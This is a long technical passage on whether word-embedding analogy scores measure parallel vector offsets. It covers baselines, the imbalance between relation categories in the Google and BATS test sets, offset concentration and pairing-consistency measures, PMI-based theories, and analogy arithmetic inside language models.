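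The size of this reversal depends on how the gain is measured, because a low baseline leaves more room for improvement. As a share of the questions that ONLY-B got wrong, the net gains are 47%, 47% and 44%, which is nearly a tie. Measured the same way against IGNORE-A, they are 47%, 42% and 38%, with the two-word window still ahead. The safer conclusion is that the embedding with the highest score had no advantage in the part of the score that needs an offset.

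The averages also hide differences between categories. The two-word window did better than the ten-word window on third-person verbs (70% versus 44%) but worse on US cities (42% versus 68%).

### The three terms inside the score

Fournier and colleagues used algebra to show where the similarity enters. Write o_a for the offset a* − a and o_b for b* − b. The method scores the right answer by its cosine with the target:

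cos(b + o_a, b*) = (b + o_a) · b* / (‖b + o_a‖ ‖b*‖)

The length of the target is the same for every candidate. If all word vectors have length 1, only the product on top affects the ranking. Multiplying it out gives b · b* + o_a · b*. Because b* is b + o_b, the second product splits again:

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

- b · b* is the within-pair similarity, which measures how close "king" and "queen" are, whatever relation joins them.
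- o_a · o_b is the similarity of the two offsets, the property that the test is supposed to measure.
- o_a · b compares the offset with the starting word. It does not contain b*, so it adds the same amount to every candidate and cannot change the winner.

Fournier and colleagues averaged each term over the questions in each of the 40 relations of the Bigger Analogy Test Set, using the Google News vectors. Within-pair similarity was the largest term. Offset similarity was positive for every relation but almost always smaller.

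The average size of a term does not settle how much it influences the ranking. If all of b's neighbours were equally close to b, the first term would be large for each of them and the offsets would still decide between them. Individual questions show that closeness to b often does decide. Levy and Goldberg give the example "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", for which their word2vec vectors produced these cosines:

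| Candidate | With England (a*) | With London (a) | With Baghdad (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 0.153 | 0.130 | 0.631 |
| Mosul | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.755 |

"Iraq" is closer than "Mosul" to "England" and further from "London", so the offset favours "Iraq", the right answer, by 0.034. But "Mosul" is closer than "Iraq" to "Baghdad" by 0.124, so the method answers "Mosul".

Errors on verbs follow the same pattern. Levy and Goldberg found that a wrong answer was over ten times more likely to be the right verb in the wrong form than a different verb in the right form. The method usually stayed close to b and missed the relation the question was about.

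Rogers and colleagues held b and b* fixed as "marry" and "remarry" and tried ten example pairs, such as "tell" and "retell". Only "apply" and "reapply" produced "remarry". The other nine gave "marries" and "marrying" three times each, and "fiancée", "betrothed" and "eloped" once each. The choice of offset changed the answer, but nearly always to another word closely associated with "marry".

Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, warn that a theory of why the arithmetic scores well may explain something of secondary interest, because parallel directions contribute only a small part of the score. They tested the theory that the arithmetic succeeds when one pair of words, such as "king" and "woman", occurs in the same contexts as another, such as "man" and "queen". For each pair like "king" and "woman", they ranked about 100 million possible pairs by how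 closely their contexts matched that pair's. The predicted pair typically ranked millions of places down the list.

### Matching directions alone

If closeness to b distorts the score, an obvious remedy is to remove it and compare only directions. Levy and Goldberg tested a method of this kind, which they call PairDirection:

b* = argmax cos(x − b, a* − a)

This method chooses the word whose offset from b is closest in direction to a* − a, however far the word is from b. It was tested with word2vec vectors on the Google test set and on 8,000 grammar questions from Microsoft Research. In both tests, the answer can be any word in a 189,533-word vocabulary except the input words.

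They also used a set from the 2012 SemEval competition, which does not require searching the vocabulary. The program receives a few pairs that illustrate a relation, such as king–crown and police–badge, and ranks other pairs, such as wife–ring, by how well they fit it.

| Test | Candidates | Offset method | PairDirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Whole vocabulary | 62.7% | 14.5% |
| Microsoft Research | Whole vocabulary | 54.0% | 9.3% |
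| SemEval | Pairs supplied | 38.5% | 44.8% |

Matching directions fails when the answer can be any word in the vocabulary. For "man is to woman as king is to what?", Levy and Goldberg expect the method to find female words unrelated to royalty. On the SemEval questions, where every candidate is already related to its partner, matching directions scores six points higher than the offset method.

The failure on the open tests shows only that some other word usually has an offset more nearly parallel to the example than b* has, not that the vectors hold no consistent directions. Fournier and colleagues object that this leaves open how much similarity between offsets would count as a regularity. The SemEval result suggests that direction does carry information about the relation when the candidates differ little in closeness.

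### Accuracy falls with distance

Rogers and colleagues grouped the 98,000 questions of the Bigger Analogy Test Set by the cosine between b and b* and calculated the offset method's accuracy in each group. The shares in the table are for the GloVe vectors.

| Cosine of b and b* | Share of questions | Accuracy, GloVe | Accuracy, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 8.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 11.0% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
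| 0.2–0.3 | 13.1% | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 14.0% | 12.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 15.9% | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 14.0% | 29.7% | 27.2% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 10.1% | 56.2% | 57.8% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 10.3% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 3.1% | 85.5% | 83.5% |

Pairs with a cosine above 0.6 make up less than a quarter of the GloVe questions but account for about 60% of the correct answers. More than half of the questions fall below 0.5, and the method gets nearly all of those wrong.

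The multiplicative method, 3CosMul, follows almost the same curve. LRCos trains a classifier on examples of the answer's class, such as "sister" and "wife", and then looks for a member of that class close to b. Its curve is similar, but it does much better at middle distances. For GloVe pairs with a cosine between 0.4 and 0.5, it answers 47.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 17.3% for the offset method. The offset method therefore fails on some distant pairs even though the vectors contain information that would lead to the answer.

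These curves alone cannot prove that closeness causes success, because close pairs are often two forms of the same word, and such pairs may also have more regular offsets. Fournier and colleagues found that relations with greater within-pair similarity also scored higher on pairing consistency, a measure designed to separate regular offsets from mere closeness. Linzen's baselines are stronger evidence because they remove only the offset.

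### Should related words not be similar anyway?

One reply to these findings is that similarity belongs in the test. "King" and "queen" are both royal and differ in gender, so a method that looks for the female counterpart of "king" ought to stay close to "king". Levy and Goldberg describe an analogy as changing one aspect of a word while preserving the others. Fournier and colleagues also accept that if being a capital is the main difference between "Paris" and "France", the two words should otherwise be alike.

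The reply justifies the offset method as a way of solving analogies. Any good solver needs a way to prefer "queen" to "actress", and PairDirection fails because it lacks one. The reply also implies that high within-pair similarity doesn't indicate a defect in the embedding.

The reply is much weaker as a defence of the score. Its premise is that a shared direction would make the words of a pair similar, but words can be similar for many other reasons. "Dollar" and "dollars" occur in the same kinds of sentence, and ONLY-B gets the right answer from that alone.

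Schluter makes a related point with a thought experiment. Suppose an embedding puts "Dane", "Frenchman" and "Spaniard" in one group and "Danish", "French" and "Spanish" in another. Swapping the vectors of "Dane" and "Frenchman" leaves the average similarity within each group unchanged, but an analogy that used to lead to "Dane" now leads to "Frenchman". Training that places similar words together therefore doesn't guarantee that analogies pair the right words. The thought experiment doesn't measure how often real embeddings get the pairs wrong.

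The premise that related words differ in only one respect is also false for the Google News vectors, where even the offsets for inflections have an average cosine of only 0.30 with one another. If each offset consists of a part shared by all pairs and a part specific to its own pair, the shared part makes up about 30% of the offset's squared length and the specific part about 70%.

Rogers and colleagues add that a word takes part in hundreds of relations and cannot be close to all the words it is related to. An embedding that puts "dogs" next to "dog" does well on a test of plurals but badly on a test of the sounds animals make. In their view, the score shows how far an embedding's neighbourhoods happen to favour the relations chosen for the test.

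Research on how people judge analogies gives the reply some support. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* compares people's answers to 846 questions with those of six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. Ranking the GloVe vocabulary by similarity to b alone (ONLY-B used as a ranking) put 84% of people's answers in the top 0.1%, compared with 78% for the parallelogram. For the models' answers, the figures were 89% and 86%. The parallelogram was better only near the top of the list, down to about 33rd place for people's answers and 80th for the models'.

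The researchers also asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how similar the two relations in a completed analogy were. The models' answers to a question tended to get better ratings than the human answers when their offsets were more nearly parallel to a* − a. Greater similarity to b did not improve ratings, and its estimated effect was slightly negative. The link between parallel offsets and ratings is weak for individual analogies, with a correlation of 0.19. Still, direction predicted which answers people thought were good better than closeness to b did, although closeness better predicted which answers people and models gave. ONLY-B gets its points from closeness alone, and the standard score does not distinguish those points from points due to direction.

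## Which kinds of relation carried the average score?

Capitals, US cities and grammatical endings account for about three quarters of the questions in the Google test set, so they determine most of the average score. The gender category, which covers pairs like "king" and "queen", has only 506 of the 19,544 questions. The table groups the 14 categories using Linzen's counts.

| Group | Questions | Share |
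|---|---|---|
| Inflections (six categories, such as plurals and past tenses) | 7,272 | 37.2% |
| Capitals (two categories) | 5,030 | 25.7% |
| US cities and states | 2,467 | 12.6% |
| Adverbs and opposites | 1,804 | 9.2% |
| Nationalities | 1,599 | 8.2% |
| Currencies | 866 | 4.4% |
| Gender | 506 | 2.6% |

Part of the imbalance comes from how the questions were built. Each pair in a list is combined with every other pair, so the number of questions grows roughly with the square of the list's length. The largest category, "all capitals", has 4,524 questions, almost nine times as many as the gender category.

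### Two ways to average

A question-weighted average is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. A category-weighted average takes the accuracy in each category first and then averages those 14 figures. If category k has n_k questions and accuracy p_k, the two are:

question-weighted = Σ n_k p_k / Σ n_k

category-weighted = (1/14) Σ p_k

If an embedding improves by ten percentage points on "all capitals" and nowhere else, its question-weighted average rises by 2.3 points. The same improvement on gender alone raises it by about 0.25 points. The category-weighted average rises by 0.7 points in both cases.

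Researchers usually report an average that weights every question equally, rather than one that weights every category equally. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, calculated both averages for the offset method. GloVe scored 79.6% by question and 67.8% by category, while skip-gram scored 75.1% and 66.6%, so GloVe's lead shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2. Drozd and colleagues attributed the gap between the two averages to the questions about capitals, which are numerous and easy.

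The choice of average can reverse a ranking. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, found only one earlier study that reported results by category, the 2014 comparison of count vectors with word2vec vectors. Accuracy in that study ranged from 10.53% to 99.41%. The count vectors led by 1.5 points overall, but averaging the published category scores puts word2vec ahead, 63.0% to 60.6%. The count vectors' overall lead came from the "all capitals" category, where they scored 93% and word2vec scored 78%.

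Weighting categories equally is an improvement, but the average still depends on how relations are divided into categories. The Google set has two categories for the capital-to-country relation and six for inflections, so these still count for more than half of a category-weighted score.

### A balanced test

Gladkova and colleagues built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) to even out the mixture. Its 40 relations, with 50 word pairs each, fall evenly into four types:

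- Inflectional relations join two grammatical forms of a word.
- Derivational relations join a word to a new word built from it with a prefix or suffix.
- Encyclopedic relations are facts about the world, such as the sound an animal makes.
- Lexicographic relations are relations of meaning, such as synonyms, opposites, and parts and wholes.

The Google set has no lexicographic category. Its "opposites" are pairs formed with a negative prefix, such as "ethical" and "unethical", which BATS treats as derivation. For the grammatical relations in BATS, Gladkova and colleagues left out words that a dictionary database lists under more than one part of speech. "Walks", for example, can be a verb or a plural noun, and its vector mixes the two uses.

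A GloVe model that scored 80.4% on the Google set scored 28.5% on BATS, which was the highest BATS score among the models tested.

Fournier and colleagues broke the BATS results down by type of relation. The table gives their figures for the usual offset method, with the input words excluded as possible answers. The GPT-2 column uses the fixed vectors that GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, assigns to pieces of text before processing them.

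| Type | Example | word2vec | GloVe | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | follow : followed | 68.6% | 64.5% | 11.9% |
| Encyclopedic | dog : bark | 19.8% | 28.1% | 1.4% |
| Derivational | create : recreate | 15.8% | 16.7% | 35.9% |
| Lexicographic | sofa : couch | 6.3% | 8.0% | 0.3% |

The word2vec scores average 27.6%. Inflections make up a quarter of the relations but account for about 62% of that average. A test maker could give the same vectors any average between 6% and 69% by changing only the mix of relation types.

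Accuracy also varies widely within a type. With one set of count vectors, Gladkova and colleagues got 77% on capitals, but no more than 28% on any of the other nine encyclopedic relations. They got 25% on male and female words, 2% on animals and their young, and 0% on animals and their shelters. Capitals make up 57% of the Google set's semantic questions, so most of those questions test an unusually easy kind of fact.

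### Why inflected forms are easy

Different forms of a word occur in much the same contexts. "Follow" and "followed" take the same subjects and objects and appear in texts on the same topics, so training gives them similar vectors. Once the test excludes b as an answer, the nearest remaining words are often other grammatical forms of b, which is why ONLY-B did so well on plurals.

Derivation usually changes a word more than inflection does. In Rogers and colleagues' examples, "happy" and "happiness" or "govern" and "government", the suffix changes the part of speech and therefore where the word can appear in a sentence. Some derived words are also rare, which leaves less text to learn from. Gladkova and colleagues thought this might explain a few of the weak categories, but other categories scored badly even though their words were about as frequent as those in easier categories.

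The closeness between forms of the same word raises scores on inflections but lowers them on some other relations. When Gladkova and colleagues asked "cherry is to red as potato is to what?", a typical wrong answer was "potatoes". Drozd and colleagues sorted the errors of their count vectors by hand and found the same problem in the relation between a member and its group. About 44% of the answers there were another form of an input word, such as "birds" when the expected answer was "flock", and only 1% were correct.

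People find inflections easy because they can follow a spelling pattern. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey of analogy research, calls such questions "trivially easy to solve" and illustrates this with an invented verb. Anyone who sees "try" and "trying" can turn "zoop" into "zooping" without knowing what it means. Word2vec can't use that pattern because it treats each word as a unit and has no access to its spelling. Its success on inflections therefore does show that the contexts in which words appear carry information about inflection, though a person could get the same score without knowing those contexts.

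### When several answers are right

The standard score allows only one correct answer per question. This suits capitals and past tenses, but many relations in BATS have several reasonable answers. Rogers and colleagues ask "trout is to river as lion is to what?" and find "den", "savanna", "zoo" and "circus" defensible to various degrees. BATS accepts several answers where its makers could list them, such as both "mammal" and "canine" for "dog", but these lists can't include every defensible answer.

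The problem is especially clear in medicine, where a disease has many symptoms and a drug may have many names. *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain* (Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier, 2017) gives the example "flu is to nausea as fever is to what?", for which both "cough" and "light-headedness" are right. If the test has a separate question for each answer, the program gives the same top answer to both questions and must get at least one wrong.

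To measure the effect, they took 25 relations from a large medical database, sampled 50 terms for each and built 61,250 analogies. About 16,000 of these had more than one correct answer. In the most ambiguous relation, which linked terms of the same type, questions had 10.4 correct answers on average.

They then scored five sets of embeddings twice, first accepting only one listed answer and then accepting any of them. Average accuracy was 10% or 11% with one accepted answer and between 10% and 12% with several. Mean reciprocal rank, which also gives credit for near misses, stayed between 0.09 and 0.12. So the single-answer rule rejects some valid answers, but it explains little of the embeddings' failure on this test. The same seems to be true of BATS, where lexicographic relations stayed hard even though the test accepts several answers.

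Newman-Griffis and colleagues also question whether two pairs in a category share the same relation. In "brother is to sister as husband is to wife", both pairs go from male to female, but the first two people are siblings and the other two are married. The offsets contain those differences as well, so accepting more answers cannot fix this problem.

### Is the unevenness itself a finding?

Rogers and colleagues argue that the score depends on which relations the test's makers happened to pick. If so, high scores on every relation are not a sensible goal. An embedding would have to place some words next to their synonyms and others next to their opposites, depending on which relation a test used for each word, and the training text could not supply that information.

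A more favourable reading treats the uneven scores as a description of the embedding. The Association for Computational Linguistics wiki page *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)* recommends using the analogy task to describe an embedding rather than to evaluate it. On this reading, the four word2vec percentages are separate results, and only their average is misleading.

There is good evidence for part of this. Gladkova and colleagues found much the same easy and hard relations in GloVe and in their count vectors, so the pattern isn't an accident of one training program. The gap between inflections and lexicographic relations also survives a change of method. Drozd and colleagues tried LRCos, the classifier-based method, on skip-gram vectors:

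| Type | Offset method | LRCos |
|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| Encyclopedic | 26.5% | 43.6% |
| Derivational | 11.2% | 45.6% |
| Lexicographic | 9.1% | 15.4% |

The middle of the ranking changes with the method. Derivational relations scored less than half as high as encyclopedic ones with the offset method but slightly higher with LRCos. For word2vec, derivational relations also scored higher on pairing consistency, which compares true pairs with shuffled ones. A low score in a category can therefore mean that the method failed to find information that the vectors contain. GPT-2's vectors scored three times as high on derivation as on inflection, which is another reason not to generalize from one set of category scores to all embeddings.

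A breakdown by relation type can also reflect the word lists more than the vectors. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, extended BATS to 100 or more pairs per relation and tested GloVe and two language models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. For each relation, they looked for a linear formula that gives zero for related pairs and a clearly larger value for unrelated ones. The error was zero for inflectional and derivational relations in all three models, about 0.45 to 0.47 for encyclopedic relations, and 0.81 to 0.92 for lexicographic ones.

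They attribute the difference to relations in which one word has several partners. But their equations can perfectly fit almost any one-to-one list with fewer pairs than the vectors have numbers, even if the pairs are random. Their derivational lists have at most 202 pairs, and the GloVe vectors have 300 numbers. Without a test on shuffled pairs, the zeros are not evidence that the models encode these relations in a special way.

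Xia and Kalita (2025) give stronger evidence that the unevenness extends to language models in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*. They put BATS pairs into prompts for the 2021 model GPT-J and kept the pairs that it completed correctly. They used eight examples of a relation to estimate a matrix that describes how small changes in the first word's activations, midway through the model, alter the final activations. They then multiplied a new word's activations by this matrix and checked whether the result led to the same next token, or piece of text, as the full model. It did in 90% of cases for 14 inflectional and derivational relations and in 40% for the others. Adding a constant vector to the matrix's output raised these figures to 95% and 61%.

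Xia and Kalita also tried the closest equivalent of the offset method, which adds the average difference between the two words' activations. It could not reproduce the inflectional and derivational relations. In GPT-J, then, the relations between word forms are regular enough for one matrix per relation to predict the model's output, but they are not the constant offsets that high scores on inflections had suggested for word embeddings.

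## Did the regularity survive better measurement?

The regularity survived better measurement, but it is weaker than it appeared from the analogy scores, and some kinds of relation hardly show it. Fournier and colleagues pointed out that criticism of "word analogies" had often failed to distinguish the claim that the arithmetic test is a poor measure of parallel offsets from the claim that the offsets are not parallel. Barred answers and strong baselines discredit the test, but the offsets could still be parallel. They therefore measured the offsets directly, without using analogy questions.

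### Offset concentration

The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets of one relation. For countries and capitals, the calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract each country's vector from its capital's vector.
2. Scale every offset to length 1.
3. Multiply every offset by every other offset and average the results.

With N pairs and scaled offsets o_1 to o_N, the formula is:

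OCS = Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} o_i · o_j / (N(N − 1))

The score is 1 if all the offsets are parallel and close to 0 if they point in random directions. A relation with 50 pairs gives 1,225 cosines to average.

A high average can have a cause other than the relation. If all the countries lie in one region of the space and all the capitals in another, any arrow from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, even one from France to Beijing.

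A two-dimensional example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose France is at (0, 0), China at (0, 1), Paris at (3, 0) and Beijing at (3, 1). Both true offsets are (3, 0), so their cosine is 1. If we pair each country with the wrong capital, the offsets become (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine is still 0.8, because most of each offset is the gap between countries and capitals. A cosine of 0.8 would look like good evidence for a capital-of direction, but here it shows only that capitals differ from countries.

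### Pairing consistency

The pairing consistency score deals with this by comparing true pairs with shuffled ones. Shuffling keeps the same words in the same two groups and removes only the correct pairing, so the shuffled pairs serve as a matched null.

1. Keep the first word of each pair and reassign the second words at random, avoiding true pairs.
2. Compute the cosines between the shuffled offsets, as for the true ones.
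3. Measure how well a single cut-off separates the true cosines from the shuffled ones. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly drawn true cosine is higher than a randomly drawn shuffled one.
4. Repeat with 50 different shuffles and average.

A score of 0.5 is chance level, and a score of 1 means every cosine between true offsets is higher than every cosine between shuffled offsets.

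Fournier and colleagues applied both scores to the Google News vectors, using the 40 relations of BATS. They also built artificial relations that have no correct pairing. To make the mismatched pairs, they randomly paired the first words of one relation with the second words of another, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs.

| Score and word pairs | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
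|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pairing consistency** | | | | |
| True pairs | .851 | .679 | .559 | .539 |
| **Offset concentration** | | | | |
| True pairs | .295 | .156 | .198 | .031 |
| Shuffled within the relation | .111 | .088 | .170 | .015 |
| Mismatched, same type | .147 | .120 | .260 | .093 |
| Random first words | .090 | .075 | .204 | .069 |

All the artificial sets had a pairing consistency within .001 of .5, as they should.

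For inflections, shuffling lowers the average cosine from .295 to .111, so most of the parallelism depends on pairing the right words. For encyclopedic relations, the average falls only from .198 to .170, so about 86% of the parallelism remains when every word has the wrong partner. Mismatched encyclopedic pairs are more parallel than real ones, at .260 against .198, perhaps because unrelated categories lie further apart. A researcher who looked only at average cosines would conclude that the embedding encodes nonsense relations better than real ones.

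The consistency scores are low for both world knowledge (.559 for encyclopedic relations) and meaning (.539 for lexicographic relations). A score of .559 means that a true cosine is higher than a shuffled one 56% of the time. That score is an average over ten encyclopedic relations, some of which may score much higher than others. The lexicographic score is weak evidence of any regularity, particularly because the 1,225 cosines in a relation come from only 50 offsets, so they are not independent.

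The consistency score depends on the order of the cosines, not their size, so a high score does not mean that the offsets are nearly parallel. Inflections, for example, score .851 with an average cosine of only .295. Fournier and Dunbar later described the directions as closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though more alike than expected by chance.

The score also depends on how similar the two words in each pair are. When they differ in little besides the relation, the common direction makes up more of their offset. A real regularity should behave this way, but as a result, two relations with the same common direction can get different scores.

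### A different ranking of embeddings

Fournier and colleagues then compared six sets of vectors. Numberbatch and dict2vec combine text with outside knowledge about words. For BERT, another language model, they used the fixed vectors, as they did for GPT-2.

| Vectors | Analogy accuracy, inflectional | Consistency, inflectional | Consistency, derivational | Consistency, encyclopedic | Consistency, lexicographic |
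|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | .686 | .851 | .679 | .559 | .539 |
| GloVe | .645 | .860 | .710 | .623 | .550 |
| BERT | .568 | .821 | .632 | .569 | .517 |
| dict2vec | .503 | .700 | .630 | .628 | .534 |
| Numberbatch | .360 | .924 | .805 | .674 | .552 |
| GPT-2 | .119 | .651 | .732 | .513 | .508 |

Numberbatch ranks fifth in accuracy on inflections, far behind word2vec, but first in consistency on all four types. It also ranks first on inflections when the input words are allowed as answers, with 22.6% to GloVe's 22.4%. Someone choosing an embedding by the standard test would have rejected the one with the most regular offsets.

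Both measures rank the other five in the same order on inflections, except that word2vec and GloVe swap places. The old accuracy therefore had some meaning for inflections, but it didn't show that Numberbatch was an exception. On lexicographic relations such as synonyms and opposites, none of the six scores above .552.

### Relations that the offset method misses

A low analogy score does not show that an embedding lacks the relation, as the higher scores from LRCos, a classifier-based method, suggested. To find the capital of France, Drozd and colleagues train the classifier on all the other country-capital pairs, with the capitals as positive examples and the countries and some random words as negative ones. LRCos then multiplies each word's probability of being a capital by its cosine with "France" and picks the word with the highest product.

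With compressed count vectors, accuracy rose from 10.6% to 52.0% on linking famous people to their occupations, from 35.1% to 78.0% on third-person verbs, and from 18.0% to 43.1% on the case endings of Russian nouns. Accuracy on the relation between a member and its group stayed low, rising from 1.0% to 4.1%.

LRCos never computes an offset, so these gains do not require a constant direction. It can succeed whenever capitals form a recognisable group and each capital lies closer to its own country than other capitals do. Drozd and colleagues also acknowledged that a method trained on examples might ignore noise too well to be a fair benchmark.

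Another of their experiments is better evidence for a shared direction. They averaged the offsets of all the example pairs and added the result to b. On the Google test set, this raised skip-gram's average across categories from 66.6% to 78.3%, close to the 78.0% for LRCos. Averaging tends to cancel the differences between individual pairs, so we would expect this gain if each offset combines a part common to the relation with a part specific to the pair.

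### Why would offsets be parallel at all?

Word2vec's training does not ask for parallel offsets, so theorists have looked for their cause in the statistics of text. Most start from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and a context word c appear together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word as a target and one for the word as context. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the dot product of one word's target vector and another word's context vector approximates the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, minus a constant. If PMI values follow a regular pattern, the word vectors should follow it too.

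Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, had proposed the theory of shared contexts that Fournier and Dunbar later tested. They call two sets of words, such as "king" with "woman" and "queen" with "man", paraphrases if the same words tend to appear around both, and they proved that

b* = b + a* − a + paraphrase error + dependence error

The paraphrase error measures how much the two sets of surroundings differ. The dependence error reflects how much more or less often the words within each set occur together than chance would predict, and it largely cancels if this dependence is similar in both sets. The equation holds for any four words, even unrelated ones, so it explains analogies only if the paraphrase error is small for real ones.

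The pairs that the theory predicts ranked low in Fournier and Dunbar's tests, which contradicts the theory. A more basic problem is that the theory's error terms are undefined for most of the word sets it needs, because the words in those sets never appear near each other. In a Wikipedia sample of 100 million characters, they found that only 16% of the sets, such as "king" with "woman", ever appeared together within a five-word window.

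Allen and Hospedales assumed enough text to avoid sparse counts, which may exaggerate the errors that Fournier and Dunbar measured. But word2vec vectors trained on the same small sample, with the same window, did about as well on BATS as expected. The embedding apparently acquired its regularities without the co-occurrences that the explanation requires.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, need only the co-occurrence of two words at a time. Their model describes each word by a list of attributes with two values, such as royal or not royal, and male or female. It assumes that each attribute affects a word's surroundings independently of the others. The probabilities then multiply, and the logarithm in the PMI turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute:

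PMI(w, c) = f_royal(w, c) + f_gender(w, c) + …

"King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so all the other terms cancel when one subtracts their PMI values. The same happens with "man" and "woman", which leaves

PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = PMI(man, c) − PMI(woman, c)

for every context word c. The two offsets are therefore equal, provided that the embedding has enough dimensions to hold all the attributes.

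The result is quite robust. In simulations, analogies still worked after the researchers added noise and deleted 85% of the words. They also took real co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia and set the counts for all the pairs in a relation, such as "king" with "queen", to zero. Accuracy on that relation hardly fell, which makes sense if the regularity comes from the words around each partner rather than from the partners appearing together.

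Korchinski and colleagues count an analogy as correct if the right word is the nearest in the whole vocabulary to the target point by straight-line distance. Their formula allows the input words as answers, which the standard rule excludes, so it is stricter. The Wikipedia tests use a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the Google questions, many of which are about capital cities and inflections. The tests include no shuffled pairs, so accuracy is the only evidence that the model matches the text.

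Without noise, the model predicts perfectly parallel offsets, but the offsets for real inflections have an average cosine of about .3. Real word pairs must therefore differ in more than one attribute, or their attributes must interact. Korchinski and colleagues call the model a great simplification, citing words with several meanings, such as "bank", and hierarchical attributes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) extends the approach to continuous attributes.

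### The test returns in language models

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tried the analogy test on activations inside Llama-2-7b, a 2023 language model. They suspected that a word's activations hold so much other information, such as the word's spelling, that it obscures the relation between words.

To isolate meaning, they used attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In previous work, they had found "concept" heads, which copy the meaning of a word, and "token" heads, which copy its exact form. The test runs as follows:

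1. Give the model each word after a fixed phrase, as in "She travelled to Athens", and record the activations at one layer.
2. Multiply them by a matrix that combines the weights of the 80 strongest concept heads.
3. Compute Athens − Greece + China from the results, and check whether "Beijing" is the nearest of all the words in the task.

The multiplication raised accuracy on capitals from 47% to 80%, about what the model achieves when it answers the same questions after seeing five examples. Feucht and colleagues report on their project page that a matrix built from token heads raised accuracy on pairs like "code" and "coding" from around 30% to around 80%. This may help explain why Xia and Kalita, who used the whole activations, could not reproduce inflections in GPT-J by adding a constant offset.

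The experiment avoids several of the old faults. The matrices come from the model's own weights and were not fitted to analogies. Results appear separately for each relation, alongside a random-guessing baseline and a comparison that combines all the attention heads. The token heads are a further control for the concept heads, because both matrices use 80 heads. The concept heads did better than the token heads on capitals.

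Input words also count as possible answers, and Feucht and colleagues note that wrong answers were often input words in tasks such as present participles. The 80% for capitals is therefore more impressive than the same score in 2013. For b* to rank above b, the two offsets must be within 60 degrees of each other, so most capital offsets must be fairly parallel after the multiplication.

The main remaining fault is that the answer can only be a word from the task's list. A list of 23 pairs, the size of the common capitals category in the Google set, has 46 words, whereas Levy and Goldberg searched 189,533. A mistake like "Mosul" for "Iraq" is impossible if Mosul is not on the list. Feucht and colleagues also did not compare their results with shuffled pairs, so it is unclear how much of the parallelism comes from the general difference between countries and capitals.

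Some relations failed. Opposites cannot work in principle, because the vector offset from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the offset from "impossible" to "possible". Scores were also low on tasks in which many words share one answer, such as naming a word's first letter.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, kept the input items among the possible answers, citing Linzen's criticism. They trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, then built analogies from sequences that differ in the same positions. In 99.2% of cases, the nearest of all the sequences in the test was the right one. They also tested language models on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef".

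Zhang and McCoy's explanation resembles the attribute model. If a sentence's representation is a sum of parts, each tying a word to its role, then replacing one subject with another changes the representation by the same vector, whatever the rest of the sentence is. In ModernBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, offsets between such sentences had an average cosine of .89. But Zhang and McCoy wrote these sentences to differ in exactly one place, while natural word pairs such as "France" and "Paris" differ in many ways.

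Evidence from ordinary word analogies is weaker. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* tested whether parallel offsets inside four language models predict how good an analogy seems to people. The models' offsets were much worse predictors than offsets in the older GloVe vectors. The standardised effect was .193 for GloVe, .094 for Gemma-3-27B and about .04 or less for the other three models. The test used whole activations, so it could have missed a regularity confined to a part of them, like the one Feucht and colleagues found.

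The nearest neighbour can also be the correct word but a poor match. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that in the king example, "queen" can be the closest eligible word even if the computed vector doesn't represent "queen" well.

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared offsets with a shuffled null, as Fournier and colleagues had done, instead of searching for the nearest word. They matched 18 expressions for states of water, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", with temperatures in Celsius. If the model Gemma-2-2b has a single direction for "warmer", the step from icy to boiling water should be parallel to the step from 1 to 100 °C. The average cosine between matching steps was only .07.

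The two sets of steps were still arranged similarly. Cowley and colleagues measured how similar each water step was to every other water step, did the same for the temperature steps, and correlated the two patterns. The rank correlation was .62. With shuffled labels it averaged .31, because any two steps that share an endpoint are similar, whatever their labels. Half of the apparent agreement would therefore appear even with the wrong pairs, but .62 is well above chance, since 95% of the shuffles gave .41 or less.

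The temperature result held up in two larger models. Of ten comparisons between professions, such as doctor-patient with lawyer-client, only two did better than their shuffled versions. Cowley and colleagues say they have not shown whether the models use any of this structure.

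## Can a probe score well without finding the property it is named after?

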